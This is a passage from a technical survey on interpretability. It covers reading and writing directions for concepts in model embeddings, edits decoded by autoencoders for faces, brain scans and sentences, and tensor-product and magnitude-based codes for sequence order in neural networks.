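| Map applied to the concept embeddings | Search accuracy | Faithfulness | Agreement with people |
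|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 67.1% | 53.9 |
| Orthogonal (GRACE) | 81.4% | 77.9% | 51.0 |
| Any linear map | 81.3% | 79.9% | 48.3 |
| Small neural network | 81.1% | 80.4% | 47.9 |

A less constrained map gives a more faithful reconstruction, but its weights match people's judgments less well. An unrestricted map can send "cup" and "plate" to any two vectors that help with reconstruction, so the weights may not reflect what the words mean. An orthogonal map preserves all the angles between concepts. It scores two points lower on faithfulness than a free linear map and 2.7 points higher on agreement with people.

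However, the measure of agreement can't show whether the concepts are named correctly. It compares the weights of one video with those of another, so shuffling the names of all the concepts would leave it unchanged. The names have to be checked separately. For the class "volcano", GRACE's strongest concepts were "volcano" and "chile", followed by others including "indonesia", and for "rickshaw" the strongest was "tokyo". Such associations may reveal a real bias in the data or the encoder, but they would mislead a reader who took the weights as a description of the picture. Making the embeddings readable also reduces accuracy. With CLIP on ImageNet, the rebuilt embeddings classified 48.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.9% for the originals.

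### ConceptBasis

Zhou and Gerych's *ConceptBasis* is a borderline case because it leaves the encoder frozen but reshapes its output. It trains two small non-linear networks to convert the 1,536-number embeddings from SigLIP 2, a paired image and text encoder, into new embeddings with 256 numbers. The concept directions belong to these new embeddings, so the angles between them don't describe the geometry of SigLIP 2. The method also uses labels, since a language model chose 256 concepts and labelled every image for each of them.

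The directions come from one regression of the new embeddings on all the labels together. If Z holds the centred embeddings and Y the centred labels of n images, the directions are the rows of

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹YᵀZ/n.

Each row estimates how the embedding changes with one concept while the other labelled concepts stay fixed, so it is a writing direction corrected for correlations with those concepts. In the earlier example of two concepts that agreed 80% of the time, the difference of means gave (2, 1.2) for the first concept. With plenty of data and a negligible α, this regression gives the correct (2, 0).

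During training, a penalty pushes the directions closer to perpendicular, and another loss keeps images close to their captions. Zhou and Gerych tested the result on kinds of object absent from training. They summed the directions for ten of an image's attributes and checked whether the image was among the five best matches out of 278. Overlap in the table is the root-mean-square cosine between directions.

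| Training of the added networks | Directions | Overlap | Found in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching captions only | difference of means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Matching captions only | joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Matching captions only | joint regression, then made perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| ConceptBasis | joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Correcting the directions for correlations reduced their overlap but hardly helped the search. Making them exactly perpendicular afterwards gave about half of the full improvement, and the rest required changing the embeddings. Ordinary search between images and captions stayed at about 97%.

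The new directions were worse for reading single concepts. On the 174 concepts used to test SpLiCE, their area under the ROC curve was 0.868, compared with 0.907 for the difference of means without the penalty. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because including correlated concepts in a direction can help detect the target concept. SpLiCE scored 0.536, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing.

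## Editing an embedding and decoding the result

To test whether a decoder uses the information about a smile that a probe detects in a face's embedding, a researcher encodes a photograph as z, edits z along the probe's direction, and decodes the edited vector z′. If the person in the new picture now smiles, that direction both carries the concept and affects the output.

The researcher needs to measure whether the target concept changed, whether other concepts changed with it, and whether the output is still good. People or a separate classifier should judge the concept in the decoded output, because the edit sets the probe score of z′ to whatever the researcher chose, even if the output doesn't change. As controls, the researcher can decode the unedited embedding, to see how much changes through imperfect reconstruction alone, and the embedding plus a random vector of the same length as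 the edit, to see what a change of that size does in an arbitrary direction.

### Setting a score and swapping a part

The first edit sets the concept's score to a chosen value t:

z′ = z + (t − w·z)a.

Here w is the reading direction and a is the writing direction, scaled so that w·a = 1. This scaling gives the edited embedding z′ the target score t, because w·z′ = w·z + (t − w·z)(w·a) = t. If t is the score of the average embedding, the edit is the same as LEACE's removal of a yes-or-no concept.

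In the two-dimensional smile example, w = (1, −0.8) and a = (1, 0). The average non-smiling face, at (−1, 0), scores −1, and smiling faces score 1 on average. Setting t = 1 moves the face to (1, 0), the average smiling face.

Many researchers have only a probe and use its weight vector both to read the concept and to edit the embedding, with a = w/(w·w). This is the shortest move that reaches the target score. In the example it leads to (0.22, −0.98), where the score is also 1. But this edit moves the face only 61% as far along the first axis as smiling does, and it lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to smiling, by nearly one standard deviation. If the decoder uses that coordinate for lighting, the picture gets a faint smile and different lighting. The picture may still look natural, since about 62% of smiling faces lie farther from their average than this point does, so researchers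 have to measure other concepts separately from picture quality.

The second edit takes the concept part from another input. If z* is the embedding of that input and P projects onto the concept subspace, then

z′ = (I − P)z + Pz*.

For a single direction, P = awᵀ, and the swap reduces to the first edit with t = w·z*. It becomes more useful for a concept with many values, such as which of 40 speakers is talking, where the target is a point in a subspace and no single number describes it. (Replacing the whole embedding is a different experiment, which the next section takes up.)

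### What a changed output proves

If the edited face smiles and the face decoded after adding the random vector doesn't, the decoder responds to movement along the vector a, at least for the faces and step sizes the researcher tried.

The result is weak evidence about w, however, because the decoder receives only z′, and w affects z′ only through the step size, t − w·z. Quite different probes could produce nearly the same pictures if used with the same writing direction. The result doesn't uniquely identify a either. If moving along some direction n doesn't change the decoder's output, adding a + n gives the same picture as adding a. Many vectors therefore pass the test, and the angles between them may mean nothing.

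Even when an edit succeeds, the decoder may also be able to get the concept from elsewhere in z. In the earlier example, where two coordinates both record smiling, a decoder might respond to either one. A decoder may also respond to a vector that the encoder never produces. To check that the encoder represents the concept along a, researchers can compare a with the difference between the embeddings of paired inputs with and without the concept. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs by adding timestamps to medical images.

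### Faces, from attribute vectors to diffusion autoencoders

This kind of editing predates diffusion models. In 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues trained an image autoencoder on celebrity photographs, averaged the embeddings of faces with an attribute such as glasses, and subtracted the average for faces without it. When they added this attribute vector to another face's embedding and decoded the sum, the image showed that face with glasses.

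Similar arithmetic worked in GANs, which are image generators trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. But a standard GAN has no encoder, so editing a real photograph requires searching for a vector that reproduces it, and the reproduction often loses details. Preechakul and colleagues avoided this search with a diffusion autoencoder, which computes z directly. They trained logistic regression on z for 40 facial attributes, and the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.925, compared with 0.891 for vectors found by searching the GAN StyleGAN. These figures, from 2021, measure how well the probes classify attributes, not how well edited pictures turn out. Scores for individual attributes ranged from 1.00 for glasses to 0.73 for big lips.

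To edit a face, they moved z along the probe's weight vector until the probe's score equalled the median score of real faces with the attribute. This is the first edit with a = w/(w·w), applied after rescaling every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. They kept the starting noise of the original photograph to preserve details such as the background.

One measure of the results was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in an image classifier. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. A face-recognition network also scored how similar the edited person was to the original, with a maximum score of 1.

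| Attribute added | FID, real faces with and without it | FID, edited and real with it | FID, edited and real without it | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 95.8 | 52.9 | 23.2 | 0.62 |
| Smiling | 11.2 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 0.82 |
| Wavy hair | 25.0 | 20.8 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Young | 36.8 | 20.7 | 11.8 | 0.89 |
| Blond hair | 39.7 | 33.5 | 6.8 | not measured |

The probe scores the edited faces as typical of the target group, but by FID they are all still closer to the group they came from. The edits may still have worked. *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that blond hair and being female are highly correlated in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used in most of this work. An edit that changed only hair colour should therefore stay some distance from the blond group. A small distance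 to the target group can be a sign that the edit changed too much. StyleGAN's edits for "male", for example, came closer to real men, at 42.9, but preserved identity less well, at 0.42.

Preechakul and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real photographs from the model's output. It recognized edited faces with 92% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the number of decoding steps, so the edited images contain traces that a human viewer may miss. The paper gives no figure for unedited reconstructions, which may have the same traces.

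### Age, glasses and the limits of subtraction

If people with glasses are older on average than people without them, a direction for glasses may also age the face. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, measured such side effects in a frozen diffusion model of celebrity faces. The model has no separate encoder that outputs z. They instead edited the activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network. These activations have 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid at every step of generation.

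They labelled generated faces with an attribute classifier, took those with the highest and lowest scores for each attribute, and averaged the differences between the two groups' activations. The edit is linear because it adds a multiple of this average to the activations. Finding a smile direction in these activations took only a few labelled faces, whereas getting a similar result from the starting noise took more than 200. As a control for a related method that uses principal components, they added random vectors of the same length. These changed the picture only slightly, and larger ones degraded it.

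To separate two attributes with directions v₁ and v₂, they subtracted from v₁ its orthogonal projection onto v₂:

v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / v₂·v₂)v₂.

They then edited faces with the original and the corrected directions and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed. In each cell below, the first number is for the original direction and the second for the corrected one.

| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
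|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

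The original glasses direction changed apparent age twice as much as it changed glasses. The correction cut that side effect from 0.68 to 0.13, but it barely reduced the age edit's effect on glasses, which fell from 0.40 to 0.38. It also increased the glasses edit's effect on hats. CLIP has its own associations between age and glasses, so some of these numbers may reflect CLIP's scoring more than the pictures.

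Subtraction can also overshoot. In the earlier example, two concepts move embeddings along separate axes and agree in 80% of the examples. If the concepts are age and glasses, the difference of means is (2, 1.2) for age and (1.2, 2) for glasses, although the true writing directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using the formula to subtract the glasses direction from the age direction gives (0.94, −0.56). This changes the age direction from 31 degrees off towards glasses to 31 degrees off away from them, so making a face older now also removes its glasses.

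The formula makes the two writing directions perpendicular, but what we want is an age edit that leaves the glasses score alone. For that, the edit has to be perpendicular to the reading direction for glasses, which in this example is close to (0, 1) when there is little noise. Subtracting 0.6 × (1.2, 2) from (2, 1.2) achieves this and gives (1.28, 0), a pure age edit. For several concepts at once, let the columns of W be the reading directions and the columns of A the writing directions. Then

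z′ = z + A(WᵀA)⁻¹(t − Wᵀz)

sets all the scores to the values listed in t. To change age alone, we keep the other entries of t at their current scores.

Separating correlated concepts is limited by the data. If every older person in the sample wears glasses, nothing in the embeddings distinguishes the two concepts. If only a few don't, the reading directions depend on those few people. Removing a strongly correlated direction can also weaken the intended edit. It reduced the gender edit's effect on gender from 0.66 to 0.39.

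Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation*, tried a simpler edit. They kept only the largest weights of a classifier for "old" and set the others to zero, on the theory that the many small weights cause the entanglement. The edit is still linear, but they used it mainly in a new diffusion autoencoder they trained, with five vectors of 512 numbers from different depths of the encoder. When people compared four versions, 76.2% preferred the new model with the small weights removed and 22.8% preferred it with all of them. Nobody chose the older diffusion autoencoder with the small weights removed, so the architecture probably matters a good deal. Which weights are small also depends on the coordinates, so the method would remove something else in a rotated embedding space with the same information.

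### Learning the two directions in pairs

The method in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) also includes a condition linking one concept's reading direction to another's writing direction. The paper uses "encoding direction" for the writing direction and "decoding direction" for the reading direction. Its models are image classifiers, so they have no decoder to generate an edited image.

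The method needs no concept labels. It learns a set of linear detectors that sort image patches into clusters, and it estimates a writing direction for each detector with the formula for patterns. Doumanoglou and colleagues noticed that concepts that exclude each other, such as car and tree, bias the estimate, because a high value for one goes with a low value for the other. They therefore estimate each direction using only the patches in which its detector finds the concept.

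The method also penalizes any overlap between a concept's reading direction and another concept's writing direction. On simulated data with three concepts in eight dimensions, the full method recovered the true writing directions. Without the penalty, the error in the recovered concept values rose from 0.06 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Training also involves editing. One version applies the formula for several concepts to move every score to its detector's threshold, where the concept's presence is ambiguous. It then adjusts the pairs to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the edited embedding, on the assumption that a classifier that depends on these concepts should be uncertain when all of them are ambiguous. After training, a user can overwrite a concept's value with one typical of images that have or lack the concept, and see how the class scores change.

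To check the pairs in real classifiers, Doumanoglou and colleagues altered the pixels of an image to raise a reading score and recorded how the embedding moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. So the encoder tends to move the embedding along the matching writing direction when the input changes to raise the reading. This is evidence about the encoder only. Testing whether the rest of the network uses the direction requires measuring how the class scores respond.

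### Matrix subspace projection

The reading and writing directions of a frozen model are whatever training happened to produce. Matrix subspace projection, the method of Li and colleagues, makes them coincide. It uses a matrix M with one row per attribute and trains it by minimizing

‖Mz − y‖² + ‖z − Mᵀy‖²,

where y lists the attributes of the input. The first term makes Mz predict the attributes. The second shrinks whatever part of z the attributes don't account for, while the autoencoder's own reconstruction loss works against it to keep the information needed to rebuild the input. Together they push the rows of M towards being perpendicular and of length 1. The edit is

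z′ = z − Mᵀ(Mz − y′),

with y′ as the new list of attributes. It is the first edit applied to all attributes together, with each row of M serving as both w and a.

Li and colleagues add the two terms to the reconstruction loss and train everything together. Their method, which they call a plugin, leaves the autoencoder's architecture unchanged but changes the encoder and decoder weights. Because the model isn't frozen, the results don't show that an ordinary autoencoder has such convenient directions.

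They trained one model on all 40 attributes in CelebA and compared it with two earlier face-editing networks, Fader Networks and AttGAN. A separate classifier judged the pictures. With the new method, changing gender altered the beard score by 0.01, compared with 0.28 for Fader Networks and 0.09 for AttGAN. When the beard was changed instead, AttGAN altered the gender score least, by 0.02 compared with 0.07 for the new method. The new method succeeded on 52% of requests for a woman with a beard, a combination missing from the training photographs, compared with 3% for Fader Networks and 41% for AttGAN.

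The method also works on text. Using an autoencoder for one-sentence restaurant reviews, Li and colleagues changed a review of a pub near one landmark into a review of a coffee shop near another, while keeping the name and customer rating. Each possible value, such as "French food", had its own entry in y.

### Brain scans

Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders*, applied the linear edit to three-dimensional brain MRI scans. Their encoder outputs an embedding of 768 numbers per scan. A linear classifier trained on these embeddings distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 84% accuracy. They then added a multiple of the classifier's weight vector to a scan's embedding, kept the scan's own noise and decoded the result.

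When the embedding of a patient's scan was moved towards "healthy", the decoded image showed a larger hippocampus, which is important for memory, and smaller fluid-filled ventricles. The change grew with the step size. The opposite edit made a healthy brain look more atrophied. These are the right anatomical changes for the disease, but the evidence is a few example images and a qualitative check by a clinical expert. There are no measurements of brain volume across patients, and no comparison with a random direction or with the difference of means.

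Lozupone and colleagues caution that disease and age may be correlated. The average ages of their two groups differ by only about a year (76.4 and 75.4), so an imbalance in the sample probably isn't the main risk. But normal ageing also shrinks the hippocampus and enlarges the ventricles, so an edit for disease could easily make a brain look younger as well as healthier. Lozupone and colleagues had already trained a linear predictor of age with an average error of 4.2 years. They could have checked for this effect with little extra work by encoding the edited scans again and applying the predictor.

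### Simpler sentences through SONAR

SONAR's decoder can also turn an edited vector into text. In *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, Shardlow (2025) kept SONAR's encoder and decoder frozen and trained a small network to map the embedding of a complicated sentence to that of a simpler version. The training data were about 488,000 pairs of English sentences, mostly from Wikipedia and Simple Wikipedia.

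This map is a multi-layer perceptron rather than a linear projection, with 2,048 hidden units and about 4.2 million parameters. The description doesn't specify an activation function, but a multi-layer perceptron normally has one, and without it the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The experiment shows that the frozen decoder can produce simpler sentences from altered vectors, but not that simplicity has a writing direction. The study could have tested that with a baseline that adds the average difference between simple and complicated embeddings, but it didn't include one.

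In a control without edits, encoding and decoding complicated sentences changed their average reading level only from 11.25 to 11.18, in US school grades. With the learned map, the level of test sentences fell from 11.7 to 8.3, close to the 8.2 of simplifications written by people.

The edits harmed meaning more. The edited sentences scored 0.59 on BLEURT, which measures how well the output matches the reference simplifications in meaning and fluency, compared with 0.72 for an earlier simplification model and 0.73 for GPT-3.5. The reading-level formula uses only word and sentence length, so an output can score as simpler because it has lost information.

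Shardlow then applied the map, trained only on English, to German and Spanish sentences. In one German sentence, Google had put 17 major museums online more than a year earlier. In the output, it had opened up more than a thousand art museums 17 years ago. Another output repeated "to explore nature" three times. BLEURT was 0.47 for German and 0.27 for Spanish. These sentences came from different sources, and the Spanish ones were medical, so language alone may not explain the drop. Without the corresponding control for German and Spanish, it is also hard to tell how much of the damage the edit caused.

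### Why an edit can fail

The edited vector may lie outside the range on which the decoder was trained, most obviously when the step is large. Taking t from the scores of real examples, as Preechakul and colleagues did, keeps the score within its normal range, but the rest of the vector can still be unusual. A swap can also combine two parts that never occur together. The distance from the average embedding, measured with the covariance of real embeddings as in the smile example, gives some warning of these problems.

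A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the embedding is usable. When Preechakul and colleagues passed a picture of a horse through a diffusion autoencoder trained on faces, the output still looked much like the horse. But the noise they recovered for it contained visible details of the picture, which this noise normally shouldn't contain. They caution that the embedding of an input so unlike the training data may no longer be usable for interpretation or interpolation.

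Information can also reach the decoder by other routes, such as the noise. When researchers reuse the noise from the unedited photograph, it may still carry traces of the old attribute. Decoding the same edited vector with new noise would test this. In the diffusion model Haas and colleagues studied, swapping all the activations of the narrowest layer between two faces swapped features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place, so edits at that layer are unlikely to control the background.

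Many image networks have skip connections, which pass the outputs of early encoder layers straight to the decoder. Li and colleagues show an image in which Fader Networks changed a woman into a man, but her original eyebrows are still visible above the new ones. SONAR's decoder receives the output language as a separate setting, so a researcher who edited a language direction in z and saw no change of language would learn little about whether z encodes language.

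A decoder can also ignore the edit, and a measure of quality alone will then be misleading. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, AttGAN had by far the best FID, 7.3 against 26.3 for Fader Networks and 35.0 for their own method, but it was often worse at editing. When AttGAN couldn't make a change, it returned the photograph unaltered, which improved its FID because FID measures similarity to real photographs.

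If the frozen decoder's output doesn't change at any reasonable step size, the researcher can decode the embedding z of a real smiling face with the noise from the unsmiling one. If the decoded face is smiling, the decoder gets the smile from z, and the proposed direction misses the part of z that the decoder uses. If it isn't smiling, the smile reaches the picture through the noise or some other channel, and an edit to z copied from a smiling face is unlikely to add it.

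## Recovering order and roles from one vector

A sum of concept vectors can represent properties of a whole face or sentence, such as smiling or tense, but not the order of items in a sequence. If an encoder adds one fixed vector for each number it reads, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 get the same embedding, v(2) + v(1) + v(7). Yet recurrent encoder-decoders, which read a sequence one item at a time and pass a single vector to the decoder, can learn to copy or reverse sequences perfectly, so their embeddings must also encode order.

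Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider representing order by treating "7 in third place" as a concept with its own vector. Twenty numbers and six positions would need 120 vectors. They object that this approach would leave "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" unrelated, and that applying it to language would require a vector for every word in every grammatical position.

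### Binding and unbinding

Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, build such combinations from shared parts. Each item in the sequence is a filler with a vector f, and its position is a role with a vector r. The outer product f rᵀ binds them into a matrix that contains every coordinate of f multiplied by every coordinate of r. The sum of these matrices represents the sequence.

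Suppose the fillers are f(1) = (1, 2) and f(7) = (3, 1), and the roles are r(first) = (1, 0) and r(second) = (1, 1).

- For 1, 7, the sum is [[1, 0], [2, 0]] + [[3, 3], [1, 1]] = [[4, 3], [3, 1]].
- For 7, 1, it is [[3, 0], [1, 0]] + [[1, 1], [2, 2]] = [[4, 1], [3, 2]].

Adding the fillers without roles would have given (4, 3) both times. To find the filler in a given role, we multiply the matrix by an unbinding vector u, whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0. Here u(first) = (1, −1) and u(second) = (0, 1).

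- In the matrix for 1, 7, unbinding the first role gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is f(1).
- Unbinding the second role gives (3, 1), which is f(7).

Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, but they don't have to be perpendicular. Six positions therefore need role vectors with at least six coordinates. A role vector corresponds to a writing direction, and its unbinding vector corresponds to a reading direction.

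A network's embedding is a list of numbers in whatever coordinates training produced. Researchers therefore flatten the matrix into a list, written vec, and add a linear map W and an offset b:

z ≈ W vec(Σ f rᵀ) + b.

Some networks have this form built in. The studies below test whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training.

### Replacing the encoder with an equation

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained encoder-decoders built from gated recurrent units (GRUs) on sequences of one to six digits. They then froze a trained network, chose a set of roles, and fitted the filler vectors, role vectors and linear map to minimize the squared distance from the encoder's embeddings. The result, which they call a tensor product decomposition network, has no recurrence or non-linear steps.

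They then replaced the encoder with the fitted equation and passed the equation's output to the original decoder without further training. Substitution accuracy is the share of sequences for which the decoder produces the whole output correctly. Unlike the edits in the previous section, this test replaces the entire embedding.

The linear map was essential. For a network that reversed sequences, substitution accuracy never exceeded 0.1% without the map and reached 99% with it. Accuracy was 99% with six role coordinates, 67% with five and 37% with four. This drop is expected, because the role vectors for six positions can be linearly independent only if they have at least six coordinates.

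The choice of roles is the hypothesis being tested. The table shows substitution accuracy, in percent, for networks that read and wrote in one direction. "Both" means that a digit's role is its position from the left together with its position from the right. Interleaving means alternating digits from the two ends of the sequence.

| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbouring digits | Place in a tree | No roles |
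|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 25 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 36 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 | 89 |

The result of sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and an equation without roles does almost as well as any other on that task. So the networks seem to keep the order only when the task requires it.

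The decoder strongly influenced the roles. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to copy sequences with a tree-shaped decoder, tree roles reached 88% and the two-sided positions only 9%. When the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional, no set of roles exceeded 18%. Those networks also copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so they may never have learned a consistent way to store order.

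The method was less successful on four sentence encoders that McCoy and colleagues tested without decoders. They measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for the original. On most tasks, roles made no marked difference. The largest gain was for SPINN, an encoder that uses a sentence's parse tree. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, agreement rose from 58% without roles to 76% with tree roles. They suggest that these encoders mostly represent which words are present, with incomplete information about structure.

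### Why 99.97% and 0.94 can describe the same fit

Zhang and McCoy applied the same method, under the name tensor product encoder, to three recurrent designs: a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM. For copying and for reversing, they generated 50,000 sequences of six numbers, each drawn from a vocabulary of 20. All six networks performed their task perfectly. The fitted equations had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% and an average R² of 0.9385.

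R² is the share of the embeddings' variance that the equation accounts for, so every error counts by its squared size, whether or not it affects the output. A decoder only has to give the correct number the highest score at each step, so its output can stay correct despite errors in directions it doesn't use and small errors in those it does. The clearest example is the plain network trained to reverse sequences, where R² was only 0.83 but the decoder reversed every test sequence correctly.

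Substitution accuracy can also overstate what the encoder represents, because the researcher gives the equation the correct items and positions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a new decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the final period. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the equation's fitted vectors. They conclude that the model realizes the structure imperfectly and that the equation removes the noise. They may be right, but the equation was given every word and its position, so the 96% does not measure how much of the sentence the model's own vector contains.

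### Sentences with a subject, verb and object

Zhang and McCoy also fitted sentences such as "the linguist will help the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which are encoders used alone, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for three language models, where they used the last layer's vector for the period. They suggest the fit is weaker for the language models because nobody trained the period's vector to represent a sentence.

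The embedding models had no decoder with which to test whether the missing part matters. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy changed the subject at a single layer and token and measured how far the model then completed the text with the new subject. They did this by adding the fitted difference between the two subjects to the original vector. The effects had a correlation above 0.999 with those of the usual method, which copies in the vector from another sentence. However, adding the difference left the rest of the original vector in place, including the quarter to a third of the variation that the last-layer equations miss. The result therefore supports the subject's term in the equation more than the equation as a whole.

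The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors with fitted ones at every layer, for all the tokens that varied between problems. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. This required roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector also had to represent the preceding tokens. GPT-OSS has no separate encoder and decoder, so these results don't carry over directly to a model that passes a single embedding from one to the other.

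### Analogies and probes from the same equation

If the equation holds, analogies between sequences follow by cancellation. Writing ⟨2 1 7⟩ for the embedding of 2, 1, 7, it implies

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩.

The terms for 3 and 0 cancel, and so do the two terms for 1 in second place, leaving 2 in first place, 5 in second and 7 in third. The difference between the second and third sequences is W vec((f(5) − f(1)) r(second)ᵀ), so it can be computed from the fitted vectors without encoding either sequence. In the recurrent networks, ordinary analogies ranked the right sequence first 99.2% of the time, and using the computed differences worked at least as well.

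A linear probe for one position also follows from the equation, in three steps.

1. Subtract b from the embedding and apply an approximate inverse of W to recover the matrix.
2. Multiply the matrix by the position's unbinding vector to get a filler vector.
3. Take the dot product of this vector with each number's filler vector and choose the highest.

All three steps are linear apart from the final choice, so they combine into a single set of probe weights. The inverse is the difficult part because the matrix had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while the embedding of the plain network or GRU had only 256. Zhang and McCoy therefore had to use a penalized inverse and tune the penalty on a batch of embeddings.

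Across the 36 combinations of network, task and position, probes trained in the usual way averaged 93.8% accuracy and the derived ones 91.5%. The derived probes fell furthest behind on the fifth number in the LSTM trained to copy, where they scored 72% and the trained probes 85%. On the first number in the LSTM trained to reverse, the derived probe scored 76% and the trained one 66%, so the trained probes were not always the best linear readings. For sentences, the two kinds differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, but for subjects in ModernBERT the derived probe scored 90% and the trained one 99%.

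### Are the filler vectors really shared?

A good fit doesn't by itself show that "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" share a filler vector. Zhang and McCoy gave fillers and roles 64 coordinates each, for 20 numbers and a few positions. With that many coordinates, the outer products of all the pairs can be linearly independent, and W can then map each one to any vector. The equation would therefore fit just as well if the network had an unrelated vector for every pair. The derived probes could work for the same reason. The 2026 paper by McCoy and colleagues acknowledges this problem, and both 2026 papers test for it by leaving some pairs out of the fitting.

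Zhang and McCoy left out one pair for each position, such as 2 in first place, and tested the equation on sequences containing at least one of those pairs. Substitution accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 82% to 100%, and R² fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. If the equation captured nothing useful about the unseen pair, we would expect R² to fall by roughly a sixth, the share of one of the six positions.

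McCoy and colleagues set a harder standard for substitution accuracy by testing sequences with several unseen pairs. If a sequence has only one, a decoder that can place all the familiar items could in principle place the remaining one by elimination. With n unseen pairs, guessing would succeed once in n! attempts, so it would always succeed for one pair but only once in six attempts for three. The substitution result of Zhang and McCoy is weak evidence by this standard, since about seven in eight of their test sequences would contain just one unseen pair if the sequences were otherwise random. In the tests by McCoy and colleagues, average accuracy was well above the guessing rate at the larger numbers of unseen pairs for 11 of 12 combinations of network design and task. The exception was a transformer trained to interleave letters. The vectors for an item in different positions therefore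 seem to be systematically related in most of these networks.

### A code based on magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a different way of storing order. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The same network reads the sequence and then writes it, receiving the symbol it has just produced at each writing step.

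Their toy model shows the mechanism. It adds the first symbol's vector at full strength, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. The two sequences from the start of this section become

- 2, 1, 7: f(2) + 0.4 f(1) + 0.16 f(7)
- 2, 7, 1: f(2) + 0.4 f(7) + 0.16 f(1).

A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and only its magnitude shows its position. To output the sequence 2, 1, 7, the model picks the strongest symbol, 2, receives it back as input and subtracts f(2). Then 1 is the strongest, and the process repeats. This works because 0.4 is less than one half, so all the later symbols together are weaker than the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

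A linear probe can't reliably identify the middle item of such a sequence. The amount of f(7) is 1 if 7 comes first, 0.4 if it comes second and 0.16 if it comes third. A linear score based on that amount can only rise or fall steadily as the amount increases, so it can't be highest at 0.4, the value for second place.

In a GRU, gates control how much of each coordinate a new symbol overwrites. In a network with 64 coordinates, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol overwrote less than the one before, whereas the gates in a network with 1,024 coordinates closed sharply at different times, so different coordinates stored symbols from different positions.

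Csordás and colleagues then froze the networks and tried three ways of changing symbols in the embedding. The first replaces the part of the embedding in a learned subspace for one position with the same part from another sequence's embedding. The second does the same with subspaces for adjacent pairs of symbols, and the third subtracts the old symbol and adds the new one at a learned strength. The first three rows give the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence, and the last two give the percentage of sequences that a linear probe read correctly.

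| Coordinates in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for one position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspaces for adjacent pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Symbol at a learned strength | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Linear probe, network trained without feedback | 31 | 89 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

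Only the networks with 48 and 64 coordinates depended entirely on magnitude. The third edit worked at every size, probably because its strength is learned separately for each coordinate, so it can imitate separate subspaces. Its success indicates a magnitude code only in networks where the other two edits fail.

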